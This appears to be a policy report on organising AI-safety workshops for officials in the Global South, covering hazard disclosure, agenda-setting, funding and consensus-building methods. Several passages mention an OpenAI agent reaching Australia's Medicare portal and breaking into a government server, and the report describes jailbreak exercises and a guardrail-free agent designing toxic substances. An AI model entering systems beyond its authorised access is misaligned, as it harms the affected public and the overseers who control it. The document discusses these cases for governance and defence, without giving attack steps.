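Officials need to know that a model could help with a biological or cyber attack, how much it would help, and what their ministry could do about it, but they seldom need to know how the attack works. For example, an official deciding whether companies that sell synthetic DNA should check their customers has to understand that a buyer could order something dangerous, how reliable the checks are, and what they cost, but she doesn't need the name of a dangerous sequence.

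The readout from Concordia AI's workshop stayed at this level. Participants noted that removing general biology knowledge from models could hold back useful research. One possible answer was to give vetted users access to models with specific knowledge, much as banks verify their customers, but participants did not reach consensus on it. The discussion did not require anyone to mention a pathogen. The published summary of the European exercises likewise covers the decisions officials faced and the gaps they found, and contains no method of attack. Using a fictional model, FlowGPT, also helps because participants cannot try the scenario on it afterwards.

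Speakers can also present evidence of a risk without giving instructions that could be misused. Suppose researchers gave two groups of beginners the same laboratory task, one group with an AI model and the other with only a search engine. A speaker could report how many in each group finished, how long they took and how sure the researchers are of the result, but leave out the task's steps. Officials would then have to take more on trust, and a vague warning is easy to exaggerate or dismiss. To address this, a specialist whom the region's governments already trust could read the full study privately beforehand and tell participants whether the summary is fair.

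Presenters can be more open about cyber misuse than about biology because most software flaws can be repaired, while dangerous biological knowledge stays dangerous. Once a flaw has been repaired everywhere that matters, a presenter can demonstrate it on a laptop with no internet connection and do little harm. If a flaw in port software, for example, is still open, the officials at the workshop need to know that the software is at risk and that someone has to fix it. The port's engineers need the technical details through a separate, secure channel.

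These meetings usually follow the Chatham House Rule, as Concordia AI's did, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule protects a speaker who criticises her own government, but it does not stop participants from repeating dangerous details. Cybersecurity teams have a stricter convention, the Traffic Light Protocol, whose red marking restricts information to the people who received it. Even that relies on 20 people keeping their word, so it is safer for organisers to leave hazardous details out. They should also have a biosecurity or cyber specialist check the slides in advance, because slides spread more widely than talks.

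Hands-on sessions need the same care. Participants who want to try jailbreaking a chatbot can aim for something harmless, such as a made-up password that the organiser has told the model to keep secret. They learn how easily the safeguards fail without seeing instructions for making a poison. A trick that works on the password may also work on harmful requests, so the organiser should report successful attempts to the developer and leave them out of the handout.

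## Which risks belong on the agenda, and who decides?

Officials who spend an hour of a workshop on jailbreaking or biological misuse cannot spend it on phone fraud or on welfare systems that wrongly reject applicants. Organisers have to choose which risks to cover, and researchers and officials in Africa and Latin America disagree about which ones they should pick. Some also suspect that whoever funds the meeting has already decided.

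### The case for frontier risk

The simplest argument for putting misuse and loss of control on the agenda is that harm from either can cross borders. An engineered virus could reach any country, and OpenAI's agent reached Australia's Medicare portal.

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) add that poorer countries could suffer the worst damage. They expect AI to outperform people at many kinds of paid work within five to ten years, and ask what this would do to countries with weak institutions, recurring wars or economies built on cheap labour. They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier conflicts, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and systems that act against human values, with extinction as the worst case.

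Only the last of these six is loss of control. The other five are mostly larger versions of harms that critics of the frontier agenda already complain about, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The argument relies on expert predictions about future systems and the authors' reasoning about their effects, not on measured harm.

There is also an argument for acting early, because infrastructure, standards and governance arrangements are hard to reverse once they settle, as Iluobe and Selvan (2026) warn in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* If a ministry signs a ten-year contract for AI services without the right to test the models or to hear about breaches, its next minister will find those rights expensive to add. But the same is true of a contract for facial recognition cameras, so the argument applies to any AI system that is hard to replace, whether or not it is a frontier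 system.

### The case for harms already under way

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes "model risks", which come from what a system can do, from "deployment risks", which depend on who uses it and where. A credit-scoring system can shut out informal workers, and an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal, even if neither uses a frontier model. A frontier model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and then fail in a language nobody tested. Orembo cites the UN scientific panel's example of machines translating antibiotics as insecticides.

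Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention, but objects that international safety work measures them and overlooks other risks. She also thinks its remedies work poorly in some countries. A transparency report is useful only where courts, regulators and journalists are strong enough to act on what a company discloses.

Some of these harms are documented. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes how altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. Activists in Uganda object to police use of facial recognition cameras, which the police say helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

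Such examples show that the harms exist, but not how common they are. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Chinasa Okolo, a specialist in African AI policy, told a February 2026 roundtable that searching existing AI incident databases for "Africa" leads to entries about African Americans. Nobody can therefore say how many Africans faulty credit or welfare systems have hurt. There is likewise no reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

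Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' frequent claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about existential threats made people more afraid of such threats, but people remained more worried about present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

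The participants were members of the public in the United States and Britain, not officials. The experiments also measured worry, and an official can worry about two dangers at once. Workshop hours are limited, so a session on one risk leaves less time for others. The results therefore weaken the objection about attention but don't address the objection about time.

### What African governments put first

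Iluobe and Selvan examined what governments themselves emphasise. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They added AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union (their introduction says 12 countries). They judged the collection too small and varied for automated text analysis, so they read each document in full and graded its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They also graded how specific the strategies were about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

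All 13 countries' strategies scored high on development, but six scored low on safety and only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high. In speeches and statements, four of the ten states scored low on safety and only Morocco scored high. A government's strategy can differ from its leaders' statements. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its public statements scored low, and its prime minister said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

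When governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. Governments paid little attention to "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology and increasingly capable frontier systems. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that proximate harms get more attention because they fit existing laws and have identifiable victims, including politicians, who are often the subjects of deepfakes.

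This study doesn't quite support the claim that African governments prefer the present-harms agenda. The category of risks they neglect includes loss of control, but it also includes dependence on foreign technology, which is one of the critics' main complaints.

The study also covers what governments say in public, not what their officials would choose to learn. Language problems kept some material out, and the study reports no check of whether another reader would have given the same grades. Even if the grades were perfect, one organiser could see a government's silence about frontier risk as a gap to fill, while another could see it as a preference to respect.

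### The Mexico City meeting

On 2 September 2025, more than 30 Latin American specialists in AI, public policy and ethics met at the British embassy in Mexico City to consider what global findings on AI safety meant for their region. They concluded that the region's risks lie in how AI is applied and governed, rather than in how models are trained. PROSIC's *Principales hallazgos del Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* lists misuse of generative AI, poor data governance, technological dependence and geopolitical pressure among the risks. On this account, Latin America has enough access to the technology but lacks the capacity to govern it.

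This thin record consists of a few slides from a 15-minute talk at a University of Costa Rica cybersecurity event, whose programme PROSIC (2025) published. The speaker, Jaime Figueres Ulate, is president of the Costa Rican chapter of the Global Council for Responsible AI, according to RedCLARA's *Jaime Figueres Ulate*. In the slides, he announces a clear "regional consensus" but lists no participants and gives no decision rule. The linked summary of the conclusions was made with Gemini, Google's AI model. The participants were specialists, so the result is not the position of any Latin American government.

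The slides describe a "divorce" between global risks and real Latin American ones. However, Latin America has some input into the global list of risks. Brazil, Chile and Mexico have nominees on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report (2026), the main scientific review of the subject, although the panel gives only technical feedback.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a region that trains no frontier models can still be harmed by models trained elsewhere, as happened in Australia nine months after the Mexico City meeting. But the failures on the Australian side, an old website and a warning left in an inbox, were largely failures of governance. An organiser who accepts the Mexico City conclusion could still hold a session on AI agents that covers exposed servers and reporting rules but leaves out how developers train models to behave.

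Other experts make the same connection. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project focused on Latin America, surveyed and interviewed specialists, who ranked military use as the most severe risk and seldom discussed catastrophe without mentioning weak governance. They saw the best near-term prospects for cooperation in capacity building, incident reporting and shared lists of risks. Incident reporting is a particularly good subject for a workshop whose participants disagree about which risks matter, because the same office can take reports of a faked video, a wrongly refused pension and an AI agent on a government server.

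### Can one agenda serve both sides?

An agenda can start with a local case that leads to a frontier risk. A week after the Mexico City meeting, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI told a webinar on African AI safety how he had prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances (Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*). He warned that people with little technical expertise could misuse such systems.

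This makes biological misuse harder to dismiss as a foreign concern. A presenter should still say how much of the result anyone has confirmed in a laboratory, because a poison designed on a computer may not work. Organisers can also abuse the approach by talking about local fraud for ten minutes and catastrophe for the rest of the day. A fair test is whether an official who cares only about the local case would find the session worth attending.

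Another approach is to test AI systems under local conditions. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests designed in rich countries can miss dangers that appear where infrastructure is fragile and state capacity is weak. They define critical harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic also count thousands of deaths, but set their economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, the paper's threshold is $1 billion, while the companies' threshold is at least ten years of national output. An AI failure could therefore ruin that economy without counting as catastrophic on the companies' economic measure.

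Changing the threshold leaves out most of the harms that Orembo describes. Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe only if the harm comes suddenly and frontier AI is necessary to its scale. A credit system that slowly excludes informal workers meets neither condition. Their work therefore improves the frontier agenda for African use but does not merge it with the other agenda. They also propose how to test but report no test results.

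Local testers also need access to models, but developers grant early access voluntarily, mostly to government safety institutes. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of these institutes, and the Australian Department of Industry doesn't list it among those who met in Vancouver in July 2025. A regional workshop could start more modestly by having officials try a publicly available model on a real task in their own languages.

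The third option is for hosts and organisers to set the agenda together. In July 2025, a Brussels university research group led a workshop with co-organisers that included a South African university, a Vietnamese consultancy and non-profits from Colombia and Brazil. United Nations University's *Learning from the Global Majority* lists the workshop's priorities as capacity, safety and sustainability. The talks covered a warning system for fish farmers in Zambia and Malawi, Indigenous people's control over digital technology in Brazil, and a management standard for AI in Vietnam. The safety group discussed incompatible regulations, human rights and the confusing use of terms such as "AI safety" and "trustworthy AI".

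The workshop report mentions neither biological misuse nor loss of control. Perhaps the co-organisers considered these risks and preferred other subjects, or perhaps nobody suggested them. The main difficulty with asking participants what they want is that officials are unlikely to request a session on a risk they have never heard of, such as an AI agent breaking into a server. But organisers who overrule participants for not knowing enough can justify any agenda in the same way.

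As a reasonable compromise, each delegation could submit one problem from its own work, and these problems would fill most of the timetable. The organiser would keep one slot for a risk that nobody chose and explain the choice in the invitation. Officials could then judge whether it deserved more time, though they might still rank it low. Kenya's special envoy on technology, a panellist at the February 2026 roundtable organised by African AI safety groups, said that some scientists should study rogue AI, but that the real existential threats to Africa were threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

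### Who pays and who teaches?

Everyone who runs these workshops has something to gain. The United States and China have companies that sell AI services abroad. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* accuses both countries of "something of a digital land grab" in Africa, and points to Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in data centres there. Companies want customers and rules they find acceptable. Foundations and safety groups want governments to share their priorities. These interests don't show that anyone influenced an agenda, however, and few documents show a funder changing what a workshop covered.

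For example, the British embassy in Mexico, which hosted the September 2025 meeting, has openly tried to shape Mexican policy and has helped British companies find partners. It circulated a paper proposing a Mexican AI agency and a national AI strategy, according to Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*. It also hosted a roundtable to bring British technology firms and Mexican businesses together, as Mexico Business News' *United Kingdom, Mexico Set Path for AI and Data Sovereignty* reported in January 2026.

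Any claim that either interest shaped the meeting's conclusion would be speculative. An emphasis on governance fits the embassy's proposal for an agency fairly well, but it fits less well with the priorities of Britain's own AI Security Institute, which concentrates on serious risks such as cyber attack, chemical and biological misuse, and autonomous systems.

Companies also teach officials directly. In March 2025, Mexico Business News reported that Huawei and Mexico's national university, UNAM, had renewed an alliance on cybersecurity, 5G and AI, and would train legislators and officials. Huawei sells network equipment and cloud services, and some of the people trained may later help decide whether to buy them. This conflict of interest does not establish that the lessons are biased.

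Critics accuse AI companies of distorting the agenda in opposite directions. An essay in Undark suggests that the companies talk about existential risk because this costs them less than fixing the harm they already cause. The motive is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence about any workshop. Iluobe and Selvan, by contrast, attribute the neglect of safety partly to outside influence, and cite research that large technology firms help determine which issues governments prioritize. Okolo told the February 2026 roundtable that suppliers were "bombarding" African governments with AI products, many of them unnecessary. The pressure on governments to buy AI is therefore better documented than any pressure to worry about extinction. It would tend to produce workshops about adoption, which was the subject of most of the events described earlier.

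Safety groups have their own reasons for wanting these countries to take part. Encode Justice (2025), a campaign group, argues that including the Global South stops companies from exploiting gaps between national rules and makes international agreements look fair. Both reasons will appeal most to people who already want global rules. Iluobe and Selvan thank attendees of an effective altruism conference, and many members of that movement see AI catastrophe as a priority. But AI Safety Asia published the survey in which most of its participants put societal risks first. A group intent only on promoting catastrophic risk could easily have left that finding out.

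Critics of the frontier agenda have foreign backers too. Canadian and British public money paid for *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Rachel Adams, who co-wrote it, also wrote *Constraint to Capability* (Rosén and Adams, 2025) with a specialist at SAS, which sells AI software. Both lists of risks therefore have outside money or corporate ties behind them, and an official can't tell which list is right from who paid for it.

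Officials still have to decide whom to believe. The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted trusted companies less than any other group involved in AI governance, because of their profit motive and lack of openness. They trusted academics and civil society most, but thought these groups had too little power. But companies know things about their models that nobody else does. Ebner and colleagues recommend inviting the teams that build the models rather than policy staff. An engineer can probably better answer an official's questions about a model's failures, although her employer still decides what she may disclose.

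### Disclosure, mixed funding and local control

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Organisers can state in the invitation who is paying and how much, who chose the topics and speakers, and who saw the programme in advance. Ireri and colleagues set a good example by naming the one author whose work had British and Canadian government support. But a ministry with no training budget may accept the invitation regardless of what the organisers disclose. Officials also won't learn from these disclosures which sessions the organisers decided not to hold.

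Mixed funding makes it harder for one backer to remove an awkward subject from the agenda. Mexico's foreign ministry organised the national workshop of October 2025 with the Organization of American States, the British embassy, the World Economic Forum and Oxford's GCSCC. Partners in such a group may not all contribute money, but each would notice if another tried to take over the programme. They may still all overlook the same risk. Each may also want a speaking slot, which leaves less time for the officials.

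Local control usually means that the host government sets the agenda, and advocates of local agendas seldom mention that governments cause some of the present harms. A ministry that has just bought facial recognition cameras for the police has little reason to schedule a session on wrongful arrests. Organisers could give civil society groups a fixed share of the timetable that neither the host nor the funder can cancel, and Orembo wants these groups involved because they often see such harms first. The host may refuse, and an organiser who needs its permission to hold the workshop will find it hard to insist.

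## How do participants with different interests reach agreement?

Participants come to a workshop wanting different things. After a breach by an AI agent, for example, an official may want an early warning, a company may want its report to stay secret, and a civil society group may want the public to hear about it. An organiser who hopes for a joint text has to find wording that all of them can accept.

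Consensus here means a position that no group of participants rejects, even if nobody is enthusiastic about it, under a decision rule that everyone knew in advance. Organisers can use several procedures to reach it, alone or in combination. Participants in the research on these procedures were mostly students, specialists and members of the public. None of the experiments below took place at an AI workshop, so they show how groups tend to behave but only suggest what officials would do.

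### Interviews beforehand, then the Chatham House Rule

Work on an agreement can start weeks before the meeting. A facilitator calls each participant for half an hour and asks what a useful text would contain, what they could not accept, and who else should attend. She then sends everyone a one-page summary of where people agree and differ, without names. For 24 participants, the calls take 12 hours. That is a small effort compared with flying everyone to a meeting and discovering there that two delegations can't discuss legal liability because their parliaments are debating a bill on it.

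*The Consensus Building Handbook* (Susskind, McKearnan and Thomas-Larmer, 1999), a manual for mediators, recommends interviews of this kind, partly to help the organiser decide whether to hold the meeting. The evidence for them comes from professional experience, not controlled comparisons. An official may also tell a stranger on the telephone only her government's public position.

At the meeting itself, the Chatham House Rule keeps speakers anonymous. According to Chatham House, the London institute the rule is named after, it also protects the affiliation of everyone present. This matters at a regional workshop because, if Laos has sent only one delegate, a report that "a Lao official" criticised the draft identifies her.

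The Chatham House Rule suits the early stage, when people need to try out positions they might later drop. For example, an official can admit that nobody uses her ministry's reporting form and find out whether neighbouring countries have the same problem. Chatham House presents the rule as a way to break down barriers and agree on solutions, but offers no measurements to support this. The rule does not protect the official from people in the room, such as her own director.

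The drawback of this protection is that a strict application of the rule hides who took part. Concordia AI disclosed only that its Singapore workshop had over 20 specialists from more than six countries, so outsiders can't tell which interests were represented, which is the first thing they would need to know about any agreement.

### Silent lists: the nominal group technique

In an open discussion, the first confident speaker often decides what everyone else talks about. The nominal group technique prevents this by having people write before they speak. It takes about an hour and a half:

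1. The facilitator puts up one question, such as "What should a company tell a government after a breach?"
2. Everyone writes answers in silence for ten minutes.
3. Each person reads out one answer in turn, and the facilitator lists it without comment. They go round until nobody has anything to add.
4. The group discusses each item, mainly to clarify what it means.
5. Everyone privately ranks their top five, and the facilitator adds up the points.

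The nominal group technique is named for its silent stage, when the participants are a group in name only. In *The Effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting Group Decision Making Processes*, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) tested the technique in an experiment with 60 groups of seven people, asked to describe the job of a counsellor in a student residence. Groups using the technique came up with nearly twice as many ideas as groups that simply talked.

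This is good evidence that the technique produces options, but it doesn't show that the extra ideas were useful. Nobody in those groups had to answer to a ministry or an employer. The final ranking shows which items are popular, but a company that objects to the top item will still object to it after the ranking.

### Repeated anonymous rating: the Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, removes the conversation. Panel members rate each statement on a list, say from 1 to 9, and give a reason. The facilitator sends back the median rating, the spread and the reasons, without names. Everyone then rates the statements again, and the process repeats until the ratings stop changing or the panel reaches an agreed number of rounds. An organiser could run two rounds by email before a workshop and a third on the last afternoon.

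Suppose the statement is that developers should report a breach to the affected government within 24 hours, and the ratings cluster at 8 and 2. The reasons may show that the low raters don't object to reporting but think a company can't establish what happened in a day. The facilitator can then split the statement in two, one calling for a short alert within 24 hours and the other for a full account within ten days, and may find that most of the disagreement was about the full account.

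Repeated rating brings people's answers closer together. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer asked seven specialists how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate.

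*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews other studies, which used questions with known answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. They were also more accurate than a simple average of separate individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. These results are reasonably strong support for using the method on factual questions, such as how many hospitals in a region run software that nobody updates. The results provide little evidence about questions such as whether breach reports should be public, because those have no answer to check against.

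A facilitator who wants a particular result could also manipulate participants by misreporting their ratings. *The Delphi Technique* (Cyphert and Gant, 1971) describes a panel on the future of a school of education that had given one item a below-average rating. The researchers falsely told the panel that the item had scored highly, and the panel then rated it well above average. To guard against this, a second person, ideally from a different kind of organisation, should see the raw ratings.

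### One draft, many rounds

A group that broadly agrees must still settle on wording. If each delegation brings its own text, people defend what they wrote. Instead, one person or a small team can write a single draft for everyone else to criticise. The drafters ask what is wrong with the text, revise it and ask again. When revisions no longer reduce the objections, they put the text to a final decision. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), a popular book on negotiation, Fisher and Ury describe how American mediators took Egypt and Israel through some 23 drafts in 13 days at Camp David in 1978.

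Camp David is a poor basis for estimating how often the procedure works, because it is a famous success. The two leaders could also commit their countries, which workshop participants usually can't do. The procedure gives a lot of power to whoever writes the draft, since most participants will correct a sentence they dislike but few will notice one that was left out.

The best-known use of this procedure in AI safety is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Eight academics from Chinese, North American and Singaporean institutions prepared a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several government safety institutes. The drafters revised the text several times in response to written and spoken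 comments. They describe no vote or threshold for agreement in their account.

Some of the agreement came from the choice of subject, because the drafters left out research on AI policy and kept to technical questions. They looked for "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. They also avoided a dispute over definitions by explaining how they used each term without claiming that their usage was better than others'. Organisers of regional workshops could use all three methods, but officials who leave out policy will have little left to agree on.

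### Eighteen votes out of 24

The organiser has to decide whether the group has agreed. In *Defining Consensus* (2014), Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that researchers most often defined consensus as a percentage in agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. A group can meet that threshold even if a quarter of its participants do not agree.

In this invented example, 12 officials, six company employees and six members of civil society groups vote on a proposal. Under the proposal, a company that discovers its AI agent has broken into a public system must tell the affected government within 24 hours, and the government must keep the report secret. The proposal passes if it gets at least 75% of the votes.

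| Group | Members | For the first draft | For the redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Company staff | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Civil society | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 18 (75%) | 20 (83%) |

The first draft passes with 18 votes, exactly the number it needs. It would fail by one vote if the rule required *more* than 75%. The organiser could truthfully announce that three-quarters of participants from government, business and civil society supported the draft, but five of the six civil society members vote against it because the public would never learn about a breach.

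The outcome also depends on who is invited. If the organiser had invited eight people from each group and the rate of support within each group had stayed the same, the proposal would have received about 16 of 24 votes (67%) and failed.

A separate rule for each group reveals the disagreement. Suppose a proposal also needs two-thirds of every group. The first draft fails because it has only one of the four civil society votes it needs. The facilitator asks the five opponents what would change their vote, and they say publication. In the redraft, the government still receives the report in confidence, but it publishes a summary naming the company once the flaw is repaired, or within 90 days regardless. One official and one company employee withdraw their support, four civil society members add theirs, and the proposal passes overall and in every group.

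Rules of this kind give small groups a veto. If the requirement were 75% of each group instead of two-thirds, the redraft would fail too, because four company employees out of six is only 67%. Two of them could then block what the other 22 participants wanted, while it would take four officials to do the same. A company could also keep using the veto until the others accepted a text that required nothing. And not every conflict can be resolved by a redraft as easily as this one. The organiser should therefore set the groups and thresholds before anyone has seen a draft, and publish the count for each group even if the vote fails.

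### What does a consensus text prove?

A consensus text shows that enough participants were willing to let its wording pass. It may show more, depending on who attended, how freely they spoke and what the wording commits anyone to.

The choice of whom to invite can settle the result before a meeting starts, even if the organiser doesn't intend it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an updated edition, draws on more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Its list of contributors includes officials from India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, but nobody affiliated with a Southeast Asian government other than Singapore's. This is no reason to doubt the science, but a Cambodian official could reasonably ask who represented ministries like hers in a consensus described as global.

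Organisers usually try to avoid a one-sided group by balancing invitations, but they still have to decide what to balance. A workshop of twenty people can't represent every country, sector and opinion, and six participants from civil society don't speak for all of it. Organisers can at least help readers look for gaps by publishing the list of participants and the organisations that declined. They need to get permission for this in advance, because the Chatham House Rule otherwise prevents it.

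Deference to rank is harder for outsiders to spot. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups*, gave puzzles to American bomber crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews were most likely to adopt the correct answer if the pilot had it and least likely if the gunner did. Military crews train to follow a commander, so the effect may be weaker among diplomats from different countries. But it could easily be just as strong inside a delegation, where a junior specialist may know more about AI agents than her director.

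Anonymous rating helps participants reach agreement because a director's rating counts no more than a specialist's. But the ratings aren't anonymous if the facilitator reports them by country and each country sent only one person. An official can also rate a proposal highly in private and never defend it at home, so the ratings may overstate the support that governments will give.

Another remedy is to invite at least two people from any group likely to be in the minority, so that no one is isolated. In the experiments Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), people judged the length of lines after several actors gave the same wrong answer. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the actors' mistake only about a quarter as often. Judging lines is much simpler than judging a treaty clause, but inviting a second person takes little effort.

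Vague wording lets participants agree by postponing the argument. Concordia AI's readout calls for "clear thresholds" that would require developers to add safeguards, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus also lists agreed risk thresholds among its priorities, but neither gives a figure. Ireri and colleagues and the large developers set very different economic thresholds for catastrophe, yet they could all sign a sentence in favour of clear thresholds.

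When participants agree on a vague sentence, the facilitator could check whether they agree on more than the wording by asking two of them, from opposing groups, to write down separately what their organisations would do differently the following week. If the answers don't match, the group has agreed only on the wording, though the sentence can still be useful as a list of things to negotiate later.

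Recording dissent makes a text more informative. The drafters keep a strong sentence and add that four participants opposed it because they thought 24 hours was too short, rather than weakening the sentence until everyone accepts it. The text becomes longer and harder to quote in a speech, and some officials will refuse to have an objection recorded, even anonymously. Dissenters should write their own sentence so that it gives the right reason and does not identify them.

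### When agreement makes a group more extreme

Group polarisation means that people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied it in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* by bringing together small groups of citizens in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. In general, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with each other more than before.

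Differences shrank within each city while the gap between the cities grew, so an organiser who watched only one city would have thought the meeting went very well. Something similar could happen if researchers worried about loss of control met separately from ministries keen on adoption. Each group could reach a sincere consensus, but their two texts would be further apart than the groups' views were before they met.

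Discussion among like-minded people doesn't always make their views more extreme. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä had Finnish citizens discuss immigration, some in mixed groups and some only with people who shared their view. Every group had a facilitator and rules for respectful discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who began with negative views of immigration became more accepting of it even when they talked only to each other.

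The Finnish discussions were more structured than those in Colorado, which may explain the difference, but the country or the topic may also explain it. Organisers therefore shouldn't assume that hiring a facilitator solves the problem. Inviting a mix of participants is a safer precaution. It also helps to collect private ratings before the first session as well as after the last, so that organisers can tell whether participants already agreed or moved towards agreement during the workshop.

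### Singapore's Consensus and three other texts

Four texts from AI meetings in Asia show how much the claim of agreement can vary.

| Text | Who wrote it | What participants could correct | How far participants stand behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Committee and writing team | The whole draft, over several rounds | "Broad consensus", with no count |
| Concordia AI readout, 2024 | Organisers | Not stated | Some common views, no endorsement of the whole |
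| Chua and colleagues, 2025 | Three authors | Profiles of the countries they spoke on | Recommendations are the authors' own |
| MDDI chair's summary, 2025 | The minister in the chair | Not stated | The chair's account of what they "agreed" |

The Singapore Consensus has the strongest claim to consensus, because participants could comment on the entire text more than once and are named in it. Even so, other people stated the claim more strongly when they repeated it. The conference's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes a document that "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". The drafters wrote that they had designed it to bring together points of broad consensus. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a later article by two Singaporean government representatives on an OECD site, describes it as reflecting the "shared priorities of over 100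 AI experts".

About a hundred people attended for discussion and feedback, but none of these accounts gives the number who agreed with any particular priority or mentions anyone who disagreed. Most participants probably supported most of the list, which is long and fairly uncontroversial among safety researchers. Readers can't tell, though, whether a given priority had the support of 95 people or 55.

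The 2026 edition's 14-member steering committee includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, and an official from the Singaporean agency that helped run the process. Companies and the host government were therefore involved in the draft from the start, which could make it more practical but also less likely to include recommendations they would find awkward. A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents also draws on developers' accounts of their leading practices. The contributors describe the main text as "a scientific consensus", not a policy document, so an official who cites it as proof that the world supports a particular law is misusing it.

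Concordia AI made a smaller claim for its workshop. Its readout attributes one proposal, for early warning systems, to "some participants", and acknowledges the lack of consensus on biology. Many other statements have no attribution, such as the warning that overly harsh penalties for companies reporting incidents could discourage openness. The advice is sensible, but readers can't tell whether it came from a regulator, a company or everyone present, which would affect how much weight to give it.

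A non-endorsement clause, such as the one in the readout, protects participants whose employers might object to part of the text. It also lets organisers publish quickly, without collecting 20 approvals. However, readers who remember the conclusions tend to forget the clause.

AI Safety Asia's report needs the most careful reading, because speakers reviewed only part of it. They checked the profiles of the countries they had discussed, and Chua and colleagues incorporated their corrections. The ten recommendations did not go through this review, and Chua and colleagues state that the roundtables did not directly discuss them. The recommendations therefore do not represent an agreement among Southeast Asian participants.

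The choice of speakers also matters. The team looked for at least one expert on each country, preferably a local person. The panellist with a post in Laos worked for the UN Development Programme, and a panellist in the Vietnam session was a company's head of legal. Both may have been excellent guides to their subject, but they could not say what the Lao or Vietnamese government would accept.

The chair's summary is the shortest of the four and comes from the meeting with the most senior participants. According to MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, the ministers and officials at the May 2025 roundtable "agreed" that there was a pressing need to understand AI and its risks, and that the meeting had been valuable. But they "acknowledged" the Singapore Consensus as important, which in diplomatic language is well short of endorsing it. The chair's government had hosted the conference that produced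 the document, so she had good reason to use a stronger verb if the other delegations would have accepted one.

### Why agreement does not bind governments

Contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus spoke "in their individual capacities", and workshop participants usually do the same, even if the organiser invited them because of their jobs. A workshop text isn't a treaty, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties most people need formal authority to commit a country to one. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office.

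The practical obstacles are bigger than the legal one. A digital ministry official who supports the 24-hour reporting rule speaks only for herself, and other ministries may still object or refuse to pay. The specialists surveyed by Ebner and colleagues named missing legal authority and low political priority among the main barriers to preparing for AI risk. The same study presents informal diplomacy as a step towards binding rules, not a replacement for them.

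Organisers can slightly narrow the gap between what participants agree to and what their governments approve. Participants can accept a text *ad referendum*, which makes it provisional until their governments approve it. Before leaving, each participant can write down whose approval is needed. Some international bodies also use a silence procedure, in which the secretariat sends a text to every capital and treats it as accepted unless someone objects by a set date. This is efficient and makes it easy for reluctant governments to go along, since they don't have to state their agreement. But silence may also mean that the message went to an unmonitored inbox, as OpenAI's did in Canberra.

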